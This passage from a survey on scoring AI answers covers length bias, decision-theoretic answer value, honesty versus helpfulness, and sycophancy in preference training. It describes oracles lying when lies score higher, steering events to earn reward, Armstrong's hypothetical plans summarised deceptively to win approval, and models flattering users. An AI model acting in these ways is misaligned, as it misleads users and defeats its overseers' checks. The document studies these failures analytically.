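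The charge is so small because it grows with the logarithm of the running time. Multiplying the running time by ten adds only 3.3 bits, less than half a character. Levin had a good reason for using the logarithm. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a recent online edition of an older paper of his, explains that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem in the shortest possible time, apart from a constant factor. This is a strong result about search, but it doesn't establish how much a reader's time is worth. A charge proportional to the time would stop the oracle from repeating the question, but the designers would then have to decide how many characters to charge for each minute of the questioner's time.

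Bennett's logical depth takes the opposite approach and rewards an answer for being slow to produce. One advantage is that no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one, a property *Feasible Depth* calls the slow growth law. An oracle therefore can't make a shallow answer deep by quickly rewording it.

Unfortunately, depth gives a low score to the correct factor of N. A typical 300-digit prime is shallow for the same reason as a random string. The factor is deep only relative to N, because a very short program can compute it from N but takes a very long time to run.

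Depth can also be unstable. Its definition includes a threshold for how close a program's length must be to the shortest possible. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that, for some strings, moving this threshold by a single bit changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. These strings are specially constructed, though, and the depth of ordinary answers may be more stable.

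### Deciding what to leave out

Most good answers leave something out, so it seems sensible to specify how much loss is acceptable, as in lossy compression. The designers choose a distortion measure, which assigns a number to how bad it is for the reader to believe one thing when another is true. The oracle then gives the shortest answer that keeps the expected distortion below a limit.

If every wrong day in the road record counts as 1 and the limit is 10, the weekly rule alone is acceptable. If a missed flood counts as 1,000, the oracle has to report every flood. The method can handle the council's problem, but only after someone decides how much a missed flood counts.

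Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to separate meaningful information from noise without choosing a distortion measure. The method first describes a set of strings that share the data's regular features, then gives the data's position in that set. For the road, the set would be all the records that depart from the weekly rule on exactly ten days, and giving the position would again take 78 bits. If there is room to send only the set, the receiver can pick one of its members at random. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example, the sender transmits only that a picture shows rain, and the receiver places the drops at random.

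This would be fine for a picture of rain on a calendar, but the council would receive a record with the correct weekly closures and ten invented floods. In purely statistical terms, the dates of the floods are noise, because they follow no pattern in the record. They matter because of the bridge, which isn't in the record.

The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, makes this choice explicit. Let X be the data, A the answer and Y whatever the questioner cares about. The oracle chooses answers that minimise

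I(X; A) − β × I(A; Y)

where I(X; A) is the number of bits the answer carries about the data, I(A; Y) is the number it carries about Y, and β sets how much a relevant bit is worth. The method deals well with the camera feed. Random variation in the pixels adds to the first term and contributes nothing to the second, so the oracle removes it.

The result depends on Y. If Y is whether the river flooded the road on each day, the answer keeps the ten floods and drops the weekly closures. If Y is whether the market closed the road, the answer keeps the closures and drops the floods. Nothing in the data favours either choice. The designers also can't safely let the oracle choose Y to get the best score, because it would choose something easy to predict from a very short answer. Sometimes the questioner's situation determines Y, as when they only have to pick one road and its name is enough. Otherwise,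 somebody has to specify which information matters.

### Longer answers and higher grades

Developers of language models usually have the opposite problem, because they rely heavily on people and other models to grade answers, and both tend to give longer ones higher grades. This tendency is called length bias, although it is partly reasonable because longer answers often contain more information.

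*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken conversations with AI systems, reports a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in AI judges. People's preference for longer responses varies by language and by what they are asked to rate. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in many languages, this preference was strongest in Hindi, where people chose the longer response as the more relevant one 85.6% of the time.

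*PRIMEAPE* also found that when AI judges picked a winner in pairs that people had rated as ties, they picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Ties are informative because people saw no overall difference in quality between the two responses. The bias is not universal. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, but two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less.

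*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between paragraph-length answers, reports a similar result. In a test sample, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases. In 248 of them (59%), it chose a long answer where people had preferred a concise one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better.

The effect can be large in high-stakes fields such as medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined AI grading of medical answers. It compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions and 3 places in six-turn conversations. These figures don't show how much of the rise was undeserved, because a longer medical answer may include a warning that a shorter one omits.

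Pairs with a known correct answer make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 30 points. In the same study, which used questions about images, judges also tended to prefer more informative answers, even when those answers were wrong. Judges scored above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs. Their accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing when this share was raised to half.

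*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes an even harder test, in which the correct response is only "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a long, well-organised chain of reasoning from a strong model. A judge that prefers the wrong response is rewarding it for looking thorough.

Length-controlled evaluation tries to correct for judges' bias toward longer answers after the judges have voted. Evaluators fit a statistical model to the judges' choices, with the difference in length as one factor, and use it to estimate how often each system would win if the answers were equally long. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a model's score by padding its answers. But the correction can also remove some of the credit an answer deserves when it is longer because it is more complete, such as when one system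 lists all four roads a question asks for and another names only one.

Developers can also correct for length during training. One method subtracts a length penalty from the reward, and another, R-DPO, adds a length term to the training objective. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compared both with its own method, which is designed to keep a model's preferences from drifting away from the human ones over repeated rounds of training. The two length corrections shortened answers only to a limited extent, and the paper's own method shortened them more. The paper attributes this to the way both corrections treat the difference in length as a simple quantity to subtract. They deduct as much for a sentence of padding as for an equally long sentence that gives the dates of the floods.

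## Scoring answers by their value for a decision

The dates of ten floods are more useful to the council than a sentence of padding because the council has to decide whether to build a bridge. A score could use that decision directly, counting an answer as good if it leads the questioner to choose better among their options. Much of the theory comes from linguists and philosophers who wanted to explain what people accept as an answer to an ordinary question.

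### Questions as divisions of possible worlds

In the early 1980s, the Dutch philosophers Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed that a question divides the possible worlds into groups. Two worlds are in the same group if the question has the same complete answer in both. "Is the east road open?" splits the sixteen combinations of open and closed roads into two groups of eight, while "Which roads are open?" puts each combination in its own group. A complete answer leaves exactly one group. A partial answer, such as "at least one road is open", rules out some groups but leaves several. "The open ones" rules out no groups, so it does not count as an answer.

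*Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) describes how the theory also ranks answers. An answer is better if it rules out more groups, and if two answers rule out the same groups, the one that says less is better. A camera feed that clearly shows all four roads ranks below a plain list of the open ones, because the feed's extra detail doesn't rule out any more groups.

But on this theory only the full list completely answers "Which roads are open?", and people often want much less. Van Rooy gives the examples "Who has got a light?" and "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", where one person or one shop is normally enough. The right level of detail also varies. A woman who says she is in Helsinki knows where she is if she is stepping off a plane, but she is probably lost if she is getting out of a taxi there.

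Van Rooy explains these cases by the questioner's purpose. Suppose a traveller who wants an Italian newspaper can walk either to the station or to the palace. There are three possibilities: only the station sells it, only the palace does, or both do. With a complete answer, the traveller knows which of the three is true. "At the station" leaves two of them open, but walking to the station is right in both, so the traveller knows what to do. An answer resolves a decision if one option is at least as good as every other in all the possibilities the answer leaves open. By this test, naming one open road is enough for someone who only needs to drive into town.

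### Calculating the value of an answer

An answer can help without resolving the decision, so van Rooy also measures usefulness in numbers, using a method from statistical decision theory. The questioner has a set of options, a probability for each world, and a payoff for each option in each world. The value of an answer a is the expected payoff of the best choice after hearing it, minus the expected payoff of the best choice before:

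V(a) = max EU(x | a) − max EU(x)

Here x is any of the options, EU(x) is its expected payoff given the questioner's current beliefs, and EU(x | a) is its expected payoff after they hear the answer a.

For the four roads into town, let the payoff be 1 for arriving and 0 for meeting a closed road. The expected payoff is then the chance of arriving.

| Answer | Chance of arriving | Value |
|---|---|---|
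| No answer | 1/2 | 0 |
| "At least one road is open" | 8/15 | 1/30 |
| "The east road is open" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "The east and west roads are open, the others closed" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "No road is open" | 0 | −1/2 |

The second row is 8/15 because the answer leaves fifteen combinations, and any given road is open in eight of them. An oracle that always names an open road, if there is one, gets the questioner into town in fifteen combinations out of sixteen. The full list gives the same chance, so both have an average value of 15/16 − 1/2 = 7/16.

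The last row is awkward, because a true and complete answer scores worse than silence just for being bad news. Statisticians often use a different baseline, which is what the questioner's original plan would be worth in the light of the answer. The two measures can disagree completely. For a questioner who was going to take the east road, they give these values:

| Answer | Compared with earlier prospects | Compared with the original plan |
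|---|---|---|
| "The east road is open" | 1/2 | 0 |
| "The east road is closed" | 0 | 1/2 |

The warning scores zero on the first measure, because the other roads still offer only an even chance, and the confirmation scores zero on the second, because the plan stays the same. Averaged over the two answers, both measures come to 1/4. Van Rooy notes that these averages always agree, so someone can use either measure to choose which question to ask. But an oracle earns its reward on the answers it actually gives, so the first measure would encourage it to look for good news and the second to look for answers that change the plan.

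### Real results instead of raised hopes

*Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* (Benz, 2004) argues that these formulas go wrong because they use only the questioner's beliefs. Statisticians designed them for experiments such as test drilling for oil, where nobody chooses the result, but an answerer chooses what to say and usually knows things the questioner doesn't.

One of Benz's examples is set during a strike, when foreign newspapers are scarce. The answerer knows that the palace has received British newspapers but no Italian ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the questioner thinks there is a 55% chance of finding an Italian newspaper at the station and a 50% chance at the palace, but would raise the palace's chance to 90% if told it had received foreign newspapers. The answer "The palace has received foreign newspapers" is true and has a value of 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, but it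 leads the questioner to go to the palace, which has no Italian newspapers.

Benz therefore scores an answer by the payoff that the answerer expects it to lead to:

score(a) = Σ P(w) × u(xₐ, w), summed over every possible world w

P now stands for the answerer's probabilities, u is the questioner's payoff, and xₐ is the option the questioner will choose after hearing answer a. The misleading answer about the palace scores 0. If the answerer said nothing, the questioner would go to the station, and the score would be the probability the answerer assigns to finding the newspaper there.

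Under this rule, an answer can be valuable even if the answerer learns nothing about the subject from it. In another of Benz's examples, the answerer knows only that a man called van den Berg delivered the newspapers that morning. A questioner who knows van den Berg's usual round can work out where to go.

Benz assumes that the answerer wants exactly what the questioner wants. Potts (2007), in the lecture *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, gives an example where this assumption fails. Someone who has lost their wallet asks where it is, and the other person, who has it in their own pocket, replies that they saw it on the kitchen table earlier. The reply may well be true, so a ban on false statements would not stop the deception. An oracle's designers have to give it the same interests as the questioner by making its reward match the questioner's payoff.

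### The cheapest code for the roads

Giving the oracle the same score as the questioner does not make it truthful either. If every road into town is closed, the questioner scores 0 whatever the oracle answers, so the oracle loses nothing by claiming that one is open. Even a small penalty for length can make a shorter false answer score higher than the true one.

The oracle needs 4 bits to report whether each of the four roads, A, B, C and D, is open. But the questioner can use only one road, so the oracle can check them in order and name the first that is open. The answer is A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C an eighth of the time, so an efficient code gives more common answers shorter messages: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. If no road is open, the oracle can either lengthen D's message to 1110 and use 1111 for "none", or reuse one of the four existing messages.

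| What the oracle sends | Average length | Chance of arriving | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of every road | 4 bits | 15/16 | never |
| The first open road, or "none" | 1.875 bits | 15/16 | never |
| The first open road, or "D" if none is open | 1.75 bits | 15/16 | 1 world in 16 |
| The first open road, or "A" if none is open | 1.625 bits | 15/16 | 1 world in 16 |

No code of this kind can be shorter than the last one without lowering the chance of arriving, because the last one uses the shortest message for the extra case. With any penalty per bit, an oracle that maximises decision value will say that road A is open when every road is closed.

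If the questioner knows that "A" only means "take road A", the answer can fairly be read as advice, which can't be false. But scoring answers by their value for a decision gives the system no reason to explain this meaning, and a questioner who takes "A" as a factual claim may repeat it to a friend.

The falsehood leaves the average payoff unchanged only because the questioner has no use for the truth. If they could also stay at home, with a payoff of 0.3, the separate "none" would raise the average payoff by 0.3/16, or about 0.019. At 0.01 points per bit, the extra length would lower the score by at most 0.0025, so the honest code would score higher. Scoring answers only by their decision value therefore rewards truth only where it affects a choice in the designers' model.

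This scoring also gives full credit to "take the east road", which doesn't identify the open roads. Van Rooy recognises that an answer can settle a decision without addressing the question, and suggests also requiring the answer to be about the question.

### Truthfulness against relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice suggested that people in conversation follow certain maxims, including telling the truth and being relevant. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, treat the two as parts of one score. Truthfulness concerns what the listener comes to believe, and relevance concerns how well the listener then acts. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write such a score as

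U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Helpfulness is the listener's expected payoff, given how they will choose after hearing the statement. Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

Even a small weight on honesty solves the problem of the roads. Suppose each bit lowers the score by c. If 1 − λ is greater than c, the code with a separate "none" scores higher than the one that outputs "D". If 1 − λ is greater than 2c, it also scores higher than the one that outputs "A".

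Some lies are more tempting because they improve the listener's choice. Both research groups used a game in which a guide helps a tourist pick one of three mushrooms. Each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value, and the guide can state the value of one feature. In one round, "spots are +1" is true and helpful, "spots are +2" is false but also helpful, and "green is +2" is true but useless because none of the three mushrooms is green.

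Exaggeration helps because the model assumes that the tourist doesn't always pick the option that looks best, but is more likely to when the difference looks bigger. If two mushrooms are identical except that one has spots, which are really worth 1, then in a typical version of the model the tourist picks the spotted one 73% of the time after hearing "+1" and 88% of the time after hearing "+2". The lie adds 0.15 to helpfulness and takes 2 from honesty, so the guide should lie only if λ is above 0.93. If the payoffs were a hundred times larger and the tourist's choice probabilities stayed the same, the guide should lie whenever λ is above about 0.12. With the same λ, an oracle that is honest when the stakes are low could therefore lie when they are high, unless the penalty for lying grows with the stakes.

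Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments with a game of this kind. In the first, people's choices reflected both truthfulness and relevance. In the second, the two conflicted, and people traded one against the other by degrees rather than always putting the same one first. Everyday speech is similar. Liu and colleagues note that people asked the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact time to someone setting a watch.

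This is good evidence about people, but designers don't have to copy them. Benz allows only answers that the answerer believes to be true, and picks the most useful of these. This rule seems safer for an oracle, since it applies whatever the stakes and needs no weight λ. It would also do little to make everyday answers less useful, because an oracle can say "about half past three" and still be truthful. The main drawback would be in cases like the mushrooms, where the oracle would have to find a true answer that leads a hesitant listener to choose well.

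### What people add to "no"

Several experiments have tested whether people fit their answers to the questioner's purpose. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine scenes such as working in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay when a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The literal answer is "no", but participants could type any reply.

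In the first experiment, which had 162 participants and 30 scenes, 52% of replies offered only the best substitute, in this case iced coffee. Another 20% mentioned no alternative, 18% offered something similar but less suitable, such as soda, and 10% listed everything available. Almost nobody offered only the Chardonnay.

People could have given these replies just by naming whatever most resembled iced tea. The second experiment, with 130 participants, tested this by using two versions of each scene, with the same options but different reasons for asking. People tended to offer the option that suited the reason in their version. This is better evidence that the purpose matters, because each option's resemblance to the requested item was the same in both versions. Only 8% of replies mentioned no alternative, and 3% listed everything.

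Their explanations support the same conclusion, though less clearly. For *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) asked 50 people why a reply like "no, but we have iced coffee" was reasonable. Of the explanations, 43% mentioned what the customer wanted and 20% mentioned features that mattered for that purpose, such as being cold and non-alcoholic. Another 21% mentioned only general similarity.

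Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, developed a mathematical model of such replies. Linglib, a library of formal models of language, gives its score for a reply as

(1 − β) × information + β × value for the decision − cost

The answerer infers which goals would lead someone to ask the question, then averages the reply's value over those goals. To set the payoffs, the researchers had people rate how well each option would suit someone who wanted a particular item, on a scale up to 100. The item itself averaged 96, the best substitute 57, the similar option 36 and the unrelated one 24.

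The penalty for each item mentioned explains why people don't list everything. In Linglib's simplified version, the full list has an expected value of 7.13 and iced coffee alone has 5.56, because the list also covers customers who might want something else. Subtracting 1 point per item leaves 4.13 for the three-item list and 4.56 for iced coffee. A small bonus for information doesn't change the order.

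The fitted model predicts 62% for the best substitute, 22% for no alternative and 14% for the similar option. These predictions are close to what people did, although the model predicts hardly any full lists. But the estimate of β is 0.96 for the iced tea scenes, meaning decision value accounts for nearly everything, and only 0.29 for the scenes with two versions. According to Linglib, the project's online data also give different values from another run. The experiments support including both information and decision value, but they don't give designers a weight to use.

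### How language models compare

The 2023 study also tested GPT-3, a language model that is now very old, on the scenes with two versions. The experimenters gave it either no example or an example with an explanation, an answer, or both.

| Who answered | Best substitute only | Everything available | No alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
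| GPT-3, explanation only | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example answer | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, explanation and example answer | 45% | 9% | 0% |

Without help, GPT-3's most common reply was the full list, which covers every purpose. The example answer reduced this more than the explanation did, perhaps because it showed the model that it should name one item. Even after seeing the example answer, GPT-3 did not choose as well as people do. It offered an unrelated item in 8% of replies, while people almost never did.

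By 2025, Tsvilodub and colleagues were testing a more recent model, GPT-4o-mini, as part of a larger program. In the fullest version, the language model suggested possible goals, alternative questions and replies, and rated how well each option served each goal. The program then used ordinary probability calculations to choose a reply based on these suggestions and ratings. It matched people's answers about as well as the earlier hand-built model, and better than the same language model did when given a single prompt to reason through the steps alone. The program was weakest at judging whether a reply was true in the scene described, which is worrying for any design that relies on a ban on false answers.

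In the mushroom game, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth when they could choose any statement. Some smaller models became more helpful but less truthful when they reasoned before answering. When forced to choose between honesty and helpfulness, the two GPT-4 models strongly favoured honesty, but a prompt that stressed helpfulness shifted them towards helpfulness, much as it does with people. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will keep the same balance when its instructions change. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

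### Questions whose purpose nobody knows

All these calculations require a decision problem, and most questions don't specify one. A driver who needs one open road could ask "Which roads are open?", but so could a repair crew that needs to find a closed one. If the oracle names only one open road, the crew learns little more than which road to rule out.

Van Rooy's version of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that one question is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when it divides the worlds at least as finely. The full list is therefore at least as useful as the name of one road, whoever is asking. But the camera feed is finer still, so it is at least as useful as the list. If an oracle's answer must be at least as useful as any other for every purpose, the oracle ends up copying its data again.

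A length penalty stops this, but then the oracle has to weigh the possible purposes. Suppose the driver and the repair crew both know that the oracle names the first open road. The driver does equally well with the short code or the full list, but the crew finds a closed road 3/4 of the time with the code and 15/16 of the time with the list. The list is 2.125 bits longer, so at a penalty of 0.01 points per bit, it is worth sending if there is more than about an 11% chance that the crew is asking.

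This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but somebody has to supply the possible purposes and their probabilities unless the oracle infers them. The questioner could state the purpose with the question, and often should. But a questioner who doesn't know that a bridge has collapsed may not think to mention that they are driving a lorry.

### Questions asked from curiosity

People ask some questions purely for information, not to make a decision. Benz gives the example "Where do coral reefs grow?" and says that people who ask such questions expect a complete answer, not the name of one reef. Yet every answer to such a question seems to have a decision value of 0.

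Decision value can also favor the fuller answer. Van Rooy points out that standard measures of information are special cases of decision value in which the questioner's only goal is to learn the truth. In the roads example, suppose the questioner assigns a probability to each of the sixteen combinations, and the payoff is the logarithmic score, to base 2. The questioner's best payoff is −4 before hearing anything and 0 after hearing the full list, so the list has a value of 4, exactly its information in bits. Naming one open road now has a lower value than the full list.

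The reply is correct but of limited help, because it is based on the assumption that a curious person wants every bit of information equally. Somebody still has to decide which facts the person is curious about. The question narrows this down, but it doesn't specify how much detail about reefs is interesting.

People have intuitions about relevance that don't depend on any decision. In *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026) asked participants how probable "yes" was before and after they read an answer to a yes-or-no question, and then how relevant the answer was. The best predictor of their relevance ratings was the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the answer would be if "yes" were true than if "no" were. For example, if somebody asks whether a wedding will be outdoors, neither "it's cloudy" nor "it already started to rain" settles the question,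 but the second is much stronger evidence, and people readily see that it is more relevant.

The Bayes factor would still be a risky reward for an oracle, because scoring an answer by how much it shifts belief rewards persuasion, whether or not the belief moves towards the truth. According to Benz, the linguist Arthur Merin had earlier used the logarithm of the same ratio to measure how strongly a statement supports what a speaker wants the listener to believe. Warstadt and colleagues also found that people sometimes rated an answer as relevant even though it hadn't changed their own probability, so belief change doesn't fully explain relevance.

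### Rewarding what happens after the answer

Designers who reward an oracle for the questioner's actual payoff also lose the protection of the counterfactual oracle, which can't gain by influencing events through its answer because it is rewarded only when nobody reads it. An answer changes the questioner's payoff only if somebody reads it and acts on it, so an oracle rewarded for that payoff gains by influencing events. If every road is closed, it can earn reward by telling the questioner how to get the council to open one, or how to move the barrier themselves.

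The designers can reduce this incentive by recording the state of the roads before the oracle answers and scoring the questioner's choice against that record, so that moving the barrier doesn't improve the score. However, this works only for decisions where the designers can list the options and payoffs in advance, and the oracle would get no credit for the useful suggestion of calling the council.

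### Questioners with bad goals

Benz imagines someone in Berlin who wants the next train to Potsdam and asks where to buy a ticket. A helpful stranger might point out a shop, hand over a ticket, or say that there are no inspectors on the trains that day. If the payoff is reaching Potsdam as cheaply as possible, the last reply is best because it saves the fare. The designers can exclude that reply by making the payoff depend on buying a ticket, but then they have decided which of the questioner's goals the oracle should serve.

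The measure scores answers the same way whether the user's goal is harmful or harmless. For example, a burglar asks which of four houses is empty, and each is empty with probability 1/2. The calculation is the same as for the driver choosing a road, and an oracle that names an empty house raises the burglar's chance of finding one from 1/2 to 15/16.

The obvious repair is to count the householders' payoffs too. Without a rule against falsehood, the oracle should then lie and send the burglar to an occupied house if it expects this to do less harm than a burglary, even though the burglar might meet the owner. With the rule, its best answer may be true but unhelpful, such as "the empty houses are the ones with nobody in them". The oracle would also need a measure of what is good for everyone its answers affect. Bostrom originally argued for an oracle because the goal of answering questions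 should be much easier to specify than that. A separate rule for refusing harmful requests avoids putting everyone's welfare into the measure, but somebody still has to decide which requests are harmful.

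## Scoring answers by the questioner's approval or understanding

Scoring answers by their value for a decision requires a list of the questioner's options and payoffs, which designers seldom have. But the questioner usually knows what they wanted, so designers could ask them to rate the answer and use that rating, their approval, as the score. This requires no theory of how relevant or detailed an answer should be, and it applies to biographies and travel advice as easily as to yes-or-no questions. Developers already use approval to train language models.

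Another measure is understanding, or how closely the questioner's beliefs match the facts after they read the answer, regardless of how they feel about it. This measure should penalize a pleasing falsehood that could earn full marks for approval. But other bad answers can score well on understanding, and an understanding score is much harder to calculate than an approval score.

### Summaries that people would approve of

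In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong examined approval in his reply to Karnofsky's proposal for a tool that finds the best action and summarises it for the user. He assumed a system far more intelligent than people, with no goals except those they give it. Its best plan for preventing suffering might be a long series of computer commands, emails and research grants that nobody could judge by reading. People would have to rely on the summary, so he concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem.

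He listed some things a good summary would need:

- it is reasonably accurate;
- it leaves out irrelevant information;
- a hypothetical person outside the universe, who saw how the future turned out, would agree with it;
- its purpose is not to seduce people into carrying out the plan.

The person outside the universe matters because the plan could affect any judge inside it. Suppose the designers instead require that future humans would agree the summary was good. Armstrong gave three plans that might then score highest, depending on what counts as agreement. The system could kill everyone or lobotomise everyone, summarising either plan as "cure all humans". Or it could take over the world and rewire people's minds to approve of its summary, which promises to cure them all and give each of them a pony.

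Killing everyone meets the requirement if agreement only means that nobody objects. The other two plans produce people who would agree to anything. Armstrong thought any score based on people's reactions to a summary would be vulnerable to plans like these.

Armstrong was also pessimistic about the obvious fixes. An "objective" definition of a good summary might omit something people care about, such as their autonomy or the company of genuine equals, and the system would sacrifice it. People can choose the best of several sample summaries only if they already know what is being summarized. They know this for toy problems, but a system that summarizes toy problems well may not do the same for plans that affect the whole species. That leaves spot-checks, which he considered a weak safeguard.

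A commenter objected that he had assumed nobody could follow the system's reasoning. If the system kept readable records of its inferences, people could inspect them, perhaps with help from less powerful AI systems. Another commenter suggested that the system's plans might be more reasonable if it took people's reactions into account, because a plan that the operators would reject achieves nothing. This holds only if the operators know what they are accepting, which again depends on the summary.

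Armstrong's cases involve a system that can plan on a vast scale. Scoring by approval can also reward false answers from much weaker systems, which only have to please the person giving the rating.

### How ratings become rewards

In the usual form of preference training, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

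P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high values of r. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Suppose a questioner says they expect the east road to be open, but it is closed. The raters comparing answers can't check, and 60% of them prefer "yes, as you thought" to a correct "no". The formula then gives the wrong answer a reward about 0.41 higher, and an oracle that maximises this reward will agree with the questioner every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model and include other rewards, so real systems may not go this far, but they can still favour agreement much more strongly than the raters did.

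Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A widely cited study by Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the study also found sycophancy in five assistants, which sometimes repeated users' mistakes.

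### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the episode doesn't show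 how much of the problem came from the ratings.

The OpenAI update shows how approval can mislead developers when they choose which model to release. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a few users, who seemed to like it. The results of the company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision.

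Ratings can also hide differences between users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit every preference.

### How much people prefer agreement

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared measured sycophancy with people's ratings of the same assistants. They made four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its instructions. The first was instructed to put accuracy first, and the second had no special instructions. The third was gently agreeable but could still raise concerns, and the fourth was strongly agreeable and had to support the user even at the expense of the facts.

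The table shows their results on three tests. The first is a set of 12,032 general-knowledge questions. In the second, a simulated user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer. The third describes 1,591 personal disputes from both sides and counts how often the assistant tells each side that they are not to blame.

| Assistant | Correct without pressure | Correct after pressure | Clears both sides |
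|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Gently agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The four did about equally well on ordinary questions, so the later differences came from how they responded to the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models gave in more often when the user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

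Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the assistants: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The accuracy-first assistant averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. It also scored lower than the assistant with no special instructions on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The two agreeable assistants did no better than the uninstructed one, perhaps because it was already very agreeable. In one test, the uninstructed assistant gave more positive feedback on a piece of work in 94.7% of clear comparisons when the user said they liked it.

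A developer who trained on these ratings would move the model away from the version that best resisted pressure. But the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The ratings came from policy discussions, where there was often no right answer, and the accuracy figures came from separate tests. The instructions may also have changed the assistant's tone, and people may have disliked that more than the disagreement.

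People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the uninstructed one, although the overall difference between the four assistants was statistically borderline. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the assistants. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between assistants, but the tasks were easy and an AI system graded the emails.

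Other experiments have found clearer harm. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could keep beginners from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. These results are a particular problem for using approval as a measure, because the answer may have misled the person rating it.

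### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters may not be the main source of the problem. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of their training. The models first learned to predict text, then learned from example answers, and then had preference training. Two of them had a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

The table gives the average for the three models at each stage. The first test measures how often a model drops a correct answer when challenged, and the second measures how often it takes the user's side on a matter of opinion. The third combines several signs of excessive deference in personal advice, such as accepting the user's assumptions without question.

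| Test | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Takes the user's side | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Defers in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, which took the user's side 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after the final stage.

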